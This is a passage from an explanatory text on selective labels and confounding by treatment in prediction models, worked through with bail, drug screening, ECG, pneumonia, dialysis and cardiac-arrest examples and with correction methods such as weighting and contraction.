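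Release may also depend on more than a judge's opinion. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then has to pay. If the judge considers two defendants equally risky but only one has the money, only that defendant is released and has an outcome to record.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem as a difference between two probabilities. Here *X* is the recorded features, *Y* = 1 means the outcome occurs, and *D* = 1 means the decision lets the case through. A court wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), but a model trained on released defendants estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the risk among people a judge has already considered safe enough to release.

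Medical statisticians call a closely related problem verification bias. Doctors usually order an invasive test only for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so a study of tested patients distorts estimates of how well earlier signs predict it. The missing answer still exists, because an untested patient either has the disease or does not. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes such hidden labels from labels that never come about. A rejected loan applicant has no repayment record, and if doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody can observe whether the patient would have woken.

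#### What the decision-maker saw

Selection is easiest to correct when it depends only on recorded features. Suppose judges decide purely by age and criminal record, and both are in the data. Defendants who match on both then have the same average risk whether or not a judge released them. The released group has a different mix of ages and records from defendants as a whole, but the outcomes for each combination of age and record are still representative.

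Even this kind of selection can badly distort a test of a model. In simulations reported in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022), a model with a true AUC of 0.84 appeared to have an AUC of 0.68 when difficult cases were more likely to have labels, and 0.91 when easy cases were. The model was the same each time, and its probabilities remained well calibrated.

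Selection is harder to correct when it depends on something only the decision-maker saw. Take 200 defendants with identical files, 100 of whom have an employer waiting to take them back. The judge learns this at the hearing, but no one enters it in the data. Suppose 10% of the defendants with jobs would reoffend if released, and 40% of the others, so the true rate is 25%. The judge releases 90 people with jobs and ten without. Nine of the 90 and four of the ten reoffend, which is 13% of those released. A statistician who sees that the judge released half of the defendants with this file can count each released defendant twice, but the estimate will still be 13%.

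### A thousand molecules

Drug screening creates the same gap. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate molecules, 100 of which would be toxic to patients. Laboratory and animal tests remove 180 molecules, 80 toxic and 100 safe. The other 820 go into trials, where 20 prove toxic. The toxicity rate among molecules with a clinical label is 2.4%, compared with 10% among all the candidates.

A model trained on the 820 would underestimate the rate of toxicity and fail to learn whatever the removed molecules had in common. If the screening rejected every molecule with a certain reactive chemical group, no labelled molecule has that group, and the training data contain no evidence that it is dangerous. The 20 toxic examples are the ones the screening missed, so they are poor guides to the other 80. If the model gave the 180 removed molecules the average risk of 2.4%, it would predict about four toxic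 molecules among them instead of 80.

Testing the model on trial molecules held back from training would not expose the error, because those molecules passed the same screening. A model that predicted "safe" every time would be right for 97.6% of them. The company would discover the problem only if it used the model on unscreened molecules. If it only ever uses the model on molecules that have passed the same screening, the problem doesn't arise, because the 820 are then the right population to learn from.

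The company would not know that 80 of the removed molecules were toxic. Its records would show 20 toxic molecules, 800 safe ones and 180 unknowns. The original toxicity rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all the unknowns were safe, to 20%, if all were toxic, and the trial data alone cannot narrow that range.

Public datasets of clinical toxicity have this gap too. ClinTox, which many researchers use to test toxicity models, combines FDA-approved drugs with drugs that failed clinical trials because of toxicity. The failures make it more informative than a list of approved drugs, but every molecule in it was promising enough to give to people. DILIrank, the liver-risk database, covers only approved drugs, and the failed drugs that Geci and colleagues added had also reached human trials. Other collections, such as Tox21, include thousands of chemicals that have never been medicines, but their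 labels come from laboratory tests, which are a surrogate for outcomes in people.

Selection may also help explain why the drugs that severely injured patients' livers had rarely shown clear signs of danger in animals. Companies tend to abandon molecules that damage animals' livers, so even if animal tests caught most of the dangerous molecules, the ones that went on to injure patients would still be mainly those that had looked safe.

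### Heart disease in patients who had the test

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that a model trained on selective labels can do worse than guessing. The study examined acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart suddenly drops. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms of the syndrome clearly and others hardly at all. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, a procedure called catheterization.

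At the US hospital in the study, doctors performed catheterization within ten days of 2,437 emergency visits. After another 65,854 visits, patients received neither catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers trained three ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict whether a patient had received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, which they treated as a sign of the disease. The models predicted this fairly well in catheterized patients, with AUCs from 0.740 to 0.770.

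The untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. The scores also did worse than chance at predicting deaths within 30 days.

According to the researchers, people with normal-looking ECGs usually have the procedure because a doctor has noticed something else, such as worrying symptoms or a blood test that suggests heart damage. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore likely to be ill, and a model given only the ECG can learn to treat a normal one as a sign of illness. Among untested patients, a normal ECG suggests that the heart is healthy.

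In the researchers' simulation, the ECG could not detect 70% of the disease. From its settings, one can calculate how common disease is at the two ends of the ECG scale:

| | Disease if the ECG looks least risky | Disease if the ECG looks most risky |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the first row perfectly would rank untested patients in the wrong order.

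Schubert and colleagues then trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using records from a hospital in Chongqing where every patient had undergone the invasive test. They applied these models to the untested US patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a completely or almost blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The rate of cardiac events was 2.7% in the tenth of patients it scored lowest and 30.5% in the tenth it scored highest. The model for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. A model for all forms together had an AUC of 0.517, little better than guessing. The labels were still useful despite the selection, but only for the forms of the disease that an ECG can detect.

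The evidence for the mechanism is strongest in the simulation, where the researchers knew the truth. In the hospital data, they had to use different outcomes for tested and untested patients, and a cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. The unstable angina result also has another possible explanation, because patients with heart attacks counted as negative examples for unstable angina in the Chongqing data. The model may therefore have learned to give low scores to anyone whose ECG suggested a heart attack. Consistent with this, its scores also ranked cardiac events worse than chance among catheterized patients (AUC 0.402).

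### Ways to correct for the missing cases

#### Weighting the labels that exist

Inverse-probability weighting uses each labelled case to represent similar cases without labels. The analyst estimates the chance that a case with given features would receive a label, then weights each labelled case by one divided by that chance. If the drug company had put a random one in ten of the 180 rejected molecules into trials, it would have found about eight of those 18 to be toxic. Each of the eight would count as ten, which gives 80, and adding the 20 toxic molecules that passed the screening gives the correct total of 100.

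This works only if selection depends on recorded features, every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label, and the analyst estimates those chances correctly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on the first two conditions to get exact estimates. When a judge saw unrecorded information, the paper gives only a range of possible values.

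Overlap is the requirement that every kind of case have some chance of receiving a label. It often fails because experts make some decisions the same way every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no such defendant is released, there are no labelled cases of that kind to weight.

In the ECG simulation, weighting did not help when the analyst lacked the relevant information. The model's AUC among untested patients was 0.378, both without weighting and with weighting by the chance of a test given the ECG. It rose to 0.638 when Schubert and colleagues used the true chances, which also depended on a clinical sign hidden from the model. Training on only the detectable form of the disease also gave 0.638, but this requires labels that distinguish the forms.

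#### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Contraction, the method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Imagine that a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to a lenient judge, who releases 90, and 100 to a strict judge, who releases 70. Ten of the 70 later fail to appear. To compare a model with the strict judge, a researcher does the following:

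1. Take the 90 people the lenient judge released, all of whom have outcomes, and rank them by the model's estimate of risk.
2. Remove the 20 with the highest estimated risk, as if the model had detained them. This leaves 70, the number that the strict judge released.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 70. If there are seven, the model has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

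The researcher doesn't have to guess what a detained person would have done. The lenient judge may have used unrecorded information, but random assignment makes the two groups of defendants comparable. Without it, the lenient judge might have had easier cases.

Contraction cannot test a model that would release more than 90 people, because no judge released that many. It also assumes the model would have detained the ten people whom the most lenient judge detained, and it needs enough of that judge's cases to give a reliable count. It compares decisions but does not supply the missing labels needed to train a model.

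Economists studying bail in New York City have examined how misconduct among released defendants changes from strict judges to lenient ones, and extrapolated the pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Their estimate relies on the assumption that the pattern continues.

Other studies compare judges to estimate how a decision affects people's later behaviour. They usually assume that judges who are stricter overall are also stricter with each kind of person. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which this is false. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge is more accurate and finds more people liable overall (59% against 51%), but is much more lenient with careful people.

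In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes this difficulty from experience consulting for a small-loans company. When an AI system recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but when it recommended approving a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

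D'Amour explains a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues that starts with a randomised trial, in which people decide some cases with AI advice and others without it. The trial can measure how much better decisions are in one group than in the other, as long as an outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it. It can only set bounds on how well the AI would perform alone. If the AI would approve 12 in every 100 applicants whom officers refused, anywhere from none to all 12 might default. Combining data from both groups can narrow the range, but some uncertainty remains.

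#### Using the experts' agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' predictions. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is on record for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of getting through, they add that case to the training data with the experts' prediction as its label. They can then use weighting for the remaining cases, where experts sometimes decided one way and sometimes the other.

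They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and for those reports the researchers could see whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. On the real data, the extra labels made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because call workers had ruled out few cases with near certainty. In a partly artificial version of the data with many such cases, a model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on them, but the researchers could see this only when they included those cases in the test.

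Like the method, that test assumed the experts were right. The assumption is reasonable when experts agree because of their expertise, but they can share a misconception, as the fialuridine investigators did about patient 4D's death. The added labels are judgments made in advance, even though they are recorded in the same column as outcomes.

#### Letting some cases through at random

When developers control the decision, they can guarantee overlap. Corbin and colleagues considered a model that advises doctors against ordering laboratory tests whose results it can predict. If doctors follow the advice, the easiest cases get no labels because the tests aren't run, and the model appears to get worse. In the researchers' simulations, its measured performance fell by up to 20%. A hospital might then switch off a model that was working well.

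Their solution is to withhold some of the alerts at random, 5% in one version, and give each of those cases a weight of 20. The developers set the chance of withholding an alert themselves, so they don't need to know what else influences the doctors. The weighted results recovered the model's true performance. But when the developers withheld fewer alerts, the weights grew and the estimates became less stable, because each withheld case then represented more of the others.

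Giving a patient an unnecessary blood test to get a label does little harm, but a company can't give suspected poisons to volunteers to check its screening, and a judge can't release people who seem dangerous in order to improve a dataset. Where some experimentation is acceptable, *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* weighs the immediate losses from experimenting against the later benefits of what is learned. In the simplest version of the problem, where all cases look alike, the best policy starts out lenient and becomes stricter as labels accumulate.

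### Mistakes that outcomes do not correct

Outcome labels can correct a loan officer's mistaken approvals, which end in default, but not mistaken refusals, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The officer may refuse the next similar applicant with the same confidence, and the labels also give a model trained on them no evidence against the refusals. In the 1,000-molecule example, the company would learn that the 20 toxic molecules it let through were toxic, but never that the 100 safe ones it threw away were safe.

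Outcomes can also be missing for rejected cases when a model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses systems that observe an outcome only when their own score for a case reaches a threshold. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers an AI system with a filter that chooses which possible actions to carry out. If the filter wrongly gives an action a low score, the system may never try it and so never correct the score. The designers have to let through some actions the filter would reject, because choosing at random among those that pass still leaves the rejected ones untried.

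Training on outcomes instead of human ratings still depends on human judgment, but at an earlier stage. People decide which molecules to try or which patients to test, and those decisions determine which outcomes the model can learn from.

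## Outcomes shaped by the treatment given

Hospital records show only how patients fared under the care they received. Doctors give more care to patients they believe are in danger, and if the care works, those patients may do better than people who were never in much danger. The recorded outcome therefore reflects both the patient's underlying risk and the care doctors chose in response to the risk they perceived, a problem called confounding by treatment. A model trained on such outcomes can learn to classify a dangerous condition as safe.

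### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults treated in 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died in hospital. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients a model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, so a doctor might reasonably have considered treating such patients at home.

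*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each feature. On the other dataset, the gap was only about 0.02.

Another method produced readable if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Their explanation was that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and tend to seek help early. Doctors also consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they probably admitted these patients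 at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treated them aggressively. This was expert opinion rather than a measurement, and it doesn't separate the benefit of arriving early from the benefit of intensive care.

The model was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed. If doctors had followed the asthma rule, they might have sent asthmatic patients home because earlier ones had survived in intensive care.

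The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that fault, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they had no practical way to check what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear low-risk. The team decided to use only models that people could inspect, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find and change the weight for asthma.

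Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which adds up values from a separate risk curve for each feature. Their version also had ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, and a doctor could look at every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

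### How a correct record gives the wrong ranking

Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded features *x*, nothing else that affects survival influences which treatment they get. The recorded risk is then an average of the risks under each treatment, weighted by how often doctors chose it:

E[*Y* | *x*] = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) × E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*].

Here *Y* = 1 means death, P(*a* | *x*) is the share of these patients who receive treatment *a*, and E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*] is the share who would die if all of them received it. A model trained on outcomes estimates the left-hand side, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs the risk under each treatment, E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*].

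In an invented example, 20% of asthmatic patients die under ordinary care and 5% die under intensive care. Doctors give intensive care to 95% of them. Patients without asthma all receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die. The recorded risk for asthmatic patients is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%.

A model would therefore rank asthmatic patients as lower-risk than other patients, although they are twice as likely to die under the same ordinary care. Among 2,000 asthmatic patients, there would be 115 deaths with their current treatment, but about 400 if a hospital trusted the ranking and gave them all ordinary care.

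Every label in this example is correct. More data from the same hospitals would only estimate the 5.75% more precisely, and a test on patients held back from training would confirm it. There is also no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths in the pneumonia data. But the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, and the labels recorded deaths under unequal care. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. The labels could be exactly right for a different user. Caruana points out that an insurer setting its prices needs to predict the deaths that will actually happen, so it should count asthma as lowering the risk.

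Missing labels are a separate problem. A court has no outcome for a defendant who stayed in jail. The hospital in this example has an outcome for every patient, but the patients received different treatments. The real pneumonia data had both problems, since they also left out everyone doctors had treated at home.

Removing asthma from the model's features doesn't solve the problem either. If one patient in ten had asthma, a model that could not distinguish them would predict a risk of about 9.6% for everyone. It would no longer rank asthmatic patients as safer, but it would still underestimate the 20% risk they face under ordinary care.

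An inspector can also miss a smaller error. In the example, asthma looks protective only if more than two-thirds of asthmatic patients receive intensive care. If half of them did, their recorded risk would be 12.5%, far below the 20% they would face without intensive care. But doctors would expect it to be higher than the 10% for other patients, as it is, so nobody reading the model would have reason to question it. When an inspector finds a suspicious term, someone has to decide what to replace it with. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Medical knowledge can determine the direction of the change, but its size has to come from better evidence or from a judgment in advance.

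### Choosing the risk question

Researchers have to decide which risk they want to estimate before they can correct an estimate. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguish four questions about patients who may start a treatment after the prediction. They illustrate these questions with data on 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis for kidney failure between 1997 and 2007. During the study, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, including 248 who had received a transplant. The following estimates are for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

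| Question about the next ten years | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How likely is death, given that some patients receive transplants as usual? | 43% |
| How likely is death before any transplant? | 34% |
| How likely is either death or a transplant? | 95% |
| How likely would death be if nobody received a transplant? | 59% to 62% |

All four figures describe the same patient. The 43% is useful to someone asking about their overall prospects, and the 34% describes the danger of waiting for a donor. Planners can infer from the 95% that only about one such patient in 20 will still be alive and on dialysis. Someone deciding how much a transplant would help needs the risk without one, which is the potential outcome under no treatment.

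Van Geloven and colleagues argue that doctors cannot use the first three risks to decide whether to start treatment. Each risk depends on how often doctors have been giving the treatment, so the prediction stops being accurate if doctors change their decisions because of it.

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years under usual care, which users can easily mistake for the risk without statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers left out people already taking statins, but many of the others started during the ten years, so the estimate is lower than the risk for someone who never takes the drug. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, point out that a patient's predicted risk may be below 10% because similar patients started statins soon afterwards. In that case, the low figure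 is a reason to consider statins immediately.

Leaving a patient untreated is only one possible plan. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) defines the risk under any stated plan, such as starting a drug today and continuing with it. For the pneumonia project, the plan would have been treatment at home.

It is often unclear whether a published model predicts risk with or without later treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict how long dialysis patients will live. For five models, follow-up ended at transplant, so they implicitly estimate the risk of death without a transplant, though this was not explained for any of the five. Three models counted deaths after a transplant, and three excluded patients who received one. For the other five, the handling of transplants was not reported, so readers cannot tell what the risk estimates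 mean.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the treatment can't depend on how ill a patient looks. The death rate among trial patients with features *x* who received treatment *a* therefore estimates E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*]. In the invented example, a trial that assigned asthmatic patients to ordinary care would show the 20% death rate, but it would withhold a treatment that doctors have good reason to think saves lives. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care just to get cleaner training data is usually unethical. Researchers can more easily justify a trial for patients whose doctors are unsure what to do. Cooper and colleagues recommended randomised trials to check whether the patients their models selected did well at home.

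Trials also have practical limits as training data. According to Keogh and van Geloven, they may have strict entry rules, few patients and short follow-up. Participants may not keep to their assigned treatment. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, conclude that a trial is rarely enough by itself. To be enough, it has to take place in the population where doctors will use the model, compare the treatments they will choose between, and have all participants follow their assigned plan and stay in the study.

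### Marginal structural models

Researchers who have only ordinary medical records can try to imitate a trial by weighting patients. The method resembles the weighting for missing labels, but it uses the chance of receiving a treatment instead of the chance of receiving a label.

Suppose that doctors in the invented example also consider a patient's blood oxygen level. Half of the 2,000 asthmatic patients have low oxygen. Under ordinary care, 30% of those patients would die, compared with 10% of the other half, so the average death rate is still 20%. The doctors give ordinary care to only ten patients with low oxygen and to 90 of the others. Three of the ten die and nine of the 90 die, so the death rate among these 100 patients is 12%.

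This figure is too low because the patients in ordinary care were healthier than asthmatic patients in general. To correct it, the analyst weights each patient by 1 divided by that patient's chance of receiving ordinary care. That chance was 1% for patients with low oxygen, so each of the ten counts as 100 people. It was 9% for the others, so each of the 90 counts as about 11. The weighted number of deaths is 300 + 100 = 400 out of 2,000, or 20%, which is the correct rate.

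Treatment that can start at any time is harder to handle. Suppose researchers want to predict someone's ten-year risk of a heart attack without statins. Each year the doctor measures the patient's cholesterol and decides again whether to prescribe statins. If the researchers select only people who never took statins, they get people whose cholesterol stayed low. If they add the later cholesterol measurements to the model as features, they hide part of the drug's benefit, since statins work by lowering cholesterol. Those measurements also aren't available when the prediction is made.

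A marginal structural model uses the later measurements to calculate the weights but not to make the prediction. Sperrin and colleagues describe a version for risk prediction.

1. At each visit, estimate how likely the patient was to receive the treatment they actually received, given their earlier treatment and all their measurements so far.
2. Estimate the same chance using only their earlier treatment and the features known on the day of the prediction.
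3. Divide the estimate from step 2 by the estimate from step 1, and multiply the results for all visits to get the patient's weight.
4. Using these weights, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the starting features and the treatment at every visit.
5. To predict the risk without treatment, set the treatment to zero at every visit.

For example, suppose a patient's cholesterol rises but the doctor doesn't prescribe statins. Among people with the same starting features and earlier treatment, 50% go without statins that year, but among those whose cholesterol has also risen, only 20% go without. This visit therefore multiplies the patient's weight by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so that the patient also represents similar people who did start the drug.

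Sperrin and colleagues tested the method in simulations where they knew the true risks. In one, doctors treated half the patients at each of two visits and were more likely to treat those at higher risk. The researchers then calculated how many people each model would select if everyone with an untreated risk above 40% were to be treated. The marginal structural model selected 29.2%, a model that ignored treatment selected 2.9%, and one trained only on people who were untreated at the start selected 14.9%. The models all had the same AUC among untreated patients because they ranked people by the same single risk factor, so comparing those AUCs would not have revealed the difference.

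### When the three conditions fail

The simulation was favourable to the method because it met the three conditions the method requires. Boyer and colleagues state these conditions formally for a treatment *a* and recorded features *x*.

The first condition is that nothing unmeasured affects both the treatment and the outcome. Patients with the same *x* must have the same potential outcomes on average, whichever treatment they received. If the hospital in the example had not recorded oxygen levels, the analyst could not have corrected the 12%, even with data on more patients, and could not have detected the problem from the records alone. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the treatment decisions what they took into account.

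Their own dialysis example shows how hard this condition is to check. They estimated the risk without transplants in four ways, two of which used weights based on other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. All four estimates fell between 59% and 62%. This agreement is reassuring only if those three measurements, together with age and type of dialysis, account for everything that made patients suitable for a transplant. If surgeons also chose healthier patients using information missing from the data, the patients left on dialysis were sicker than average and the true risk without transplants is lower than these estimates.

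The second condition is overlap, which here applies to treatments instead of labels. P(*a* | *x*) must be above zero for every kind of patient. If doctors sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, there would be no asthmatic patients in ordinary care to weight, and a model could estimate their risk there only by extrapolating from other kinds of patients. When that probability is small, the estimate depends on very few people. In the oxygen example, one more death among the ten low-oxygen patients in ordinary care would raise the estimated risk from 20% to 25%.

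The pneumonia data failed this condition completely for the project's question, because they included no patients treated at home. Project members Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues said so in a 1995 paper, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They assumed that hospital patients with a very low death rate would do no worse at home, and planned to check this with data from another study that included both hospital and home patients. Weighting could at best have corrected for differences in care within the hospital, such as between an ordinary ward and intensive care.

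Treatments also have to be well defined, so that the outcome recorded under treatment *a* is the potential outcome *Y*(*a*) that the researcher means. If "intensive care" means a ventilator in one hospital and closer observation in another, the estimated 5% death rate averages over a mix of treatments that no single hospital offers. The mifepristone record had the same problem, since "takes mifepristone" can mean one tablet or a daily course. The condition also fails if one patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome, or if people would behave differently in a world without the treatment. For example, patients who knew that no transplant was available might look after themselves differently.

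The same conditions apply when researchers test the finished model. People who went untreated are a selected group, so their outcomes can't be compared directly with predictions of untreated risk. In the oxygen example, a perfect model would predict an average risk of 20% for asthmatic patients under ordinary care. Comparing that with the 12% death rate in the ordinary ward would make the model appear to exaggerate the danger. Keogh and van Geloven therefore weight the test data as well. They cite a review that found 13 studies of predictions under a stated plan, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

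### Jumps at round numbers

Confounding by treatment can also be evidence of how doctors make decisions. The danger from a failing kidney should rise smoothly as waste products build up in the blood, but doctors often start treatment when the level reaches a memorable number. If the treatment works, the recorded death rate may drop suddenly at that number. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues searched medical records for sudden jumps in risk and for places where risk falls as a measurement gets worse.

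The researchers used the same pneumonia data and three collections of intensive care records from one US hospital system. The collections cover 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span about three decades. As in the earlier pneumonia study, they fitted generalised additive models.

In the pneumonia data, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. Patients whose blood contained more than 5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, also appeared more likely to survive, although such levels indicate advanced kidney failure.

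The intensive care records show similar patterns for sodium and creatinine:

| Measurement | Pattern in the death rate | Change in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sodium (healthy range 135 to 145 mEq/L) | Rises above 145, then falls from 150; lower above 155 than at 145 | More water and electrolytes from about 150 |
| Creatinine, in the newest records | Highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Continuous dialysis becomes much more common at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL |

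The sodium pattern appears in all three collections. A model trained on any of them could learn that severely raised sodium is less dangerous than moderately raised sodium, and a hospital that used the model to set priorities might move treatment away from the patients who need it most. Some other patterns have faded. In the oldest collection, the risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another waste product, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but the rise is much smaller in recent records. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also smoothed out, but the jump at 80 remains.

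Lengerich and colleagues suggest that where risk falls beyond a threshold, patients just short of it might benefit from the treatment given to those past it. In their simulations, risk falls this way when doctors start an effective treatment too late. The real records are harder to interpret. In the pneumonia data, risk jumps upwards when blood pressure falls below 80, although treatment that starts there should make it drop. Some curves also have gaps because of how hospitals recorded the data. The pneumonia records list both normal and missing values as zero, so they contain no heart rates between 40 and 120.

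The creatinine pattern may have another explanation. People with long-standing kidney disease may have very high creatinine every day and already be on regular dialysis, while someone at 4 mg/dL may have kidneys that failed suddenly during a severe infection. If so, the second patient is in more danger for reasons that have little to do with a treatment threshold, and earlier dialysis might not help. The researchers accept that prospective studies are needed to show whether the thresholds cause the deaths. The most direct test would randomly assign patients with moderately raised creatinine to earlier or later dialysis.

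## Outcomes that a decision makes unknowable

A court that detains a defendant can't record what the defendant would have done if released, so its data contain a visible gap. A hospital that withdraws life support from a comatose patient instead records a death, which can be mistaken for proof that recovery was impossible. The patient would have died after the withdrawal whether or not the prognosis was right.

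Hospitals often face the decision to continue or withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops and the brain goes without oxygen. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, report that more than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after resuscitation, and that about 70% die there. Many arrive in a coma. They can take several days to wake, and early signs are hard to interpret. Families usually choose to continue life support when doctors think the patient has a good chance of recovery, and most choose to withdraw it when doctors see no chance.

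Doctors and families want to know whether the patient would recover with continued life support, an outcome written *Y*(support). Once doctors withdraw life support, the hospital can record only *Y*(withdrawal), which is almost always death. The label for *Y*(support) is then indeterminate, meaning the decision has made that outcome permanently unobservable.

### How a wrong prognosis disappears

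*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary patient, Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest at 62. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his family and doctor agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. If the tests were wrong, nobody will find out, just as a lender never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a hospital tests 100 comatose patients, with these invented results:

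| | Would recover with continued support | Would not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Test predicts no recovery | 6 | 54 |
| Test predicts recovery | 30 | 10 |

Doctors withdraw support from the 60 patients in the first row, and all 60 die. In the records, the test appears to have been right every time it predicted no recovery, but six of those patients would have recovered with continued support. The test also wrongly predicted that ten other patients would recover, and those mistakes are on record because treatment continued.

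The six hidden errors also distort the evaluation of later tests. If researchers tried a perfect new test on the same patients, it would predict recovery for 36 of them. Only 30 would be alive, so the test would appear to be wrong about six. Mertens and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the doctors never see the new test's results, because they are still acting on the old test.

Weighting cannot correct these records because nobody with a bad test result stayed on life support, so there is no overlap among the patients for whom the prediction matters. Researchers could create the missing cases by continuing treatment despite a bad result, but if the prognosis is right, the patient may survive in the condition that the family wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues conclude that good care for these patients often requires ending life support, which prevents researchers from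 learning whether the test works.

### What the experts thought would have happened

An expert's estimate can substitute for the missing outcome. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 had uncertain outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers counted the 564 as uncertain because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis from patients they did not expect to recover.

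Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the uncertain cases by video in groups of three or four, with access to the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. They gave 4,381 estimates, each chosen from seven ranges that ran from 0% to more than 50%.

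| Chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert put it this high | Cases where all experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The researchers chose 1% as their main threshold because doctors and other specialists in an earlier survey had considered it important for decisions. In 36.2% of cases, all the experts put the chance below 1%. In 47.9%, they disagreed about whether it reached that level.

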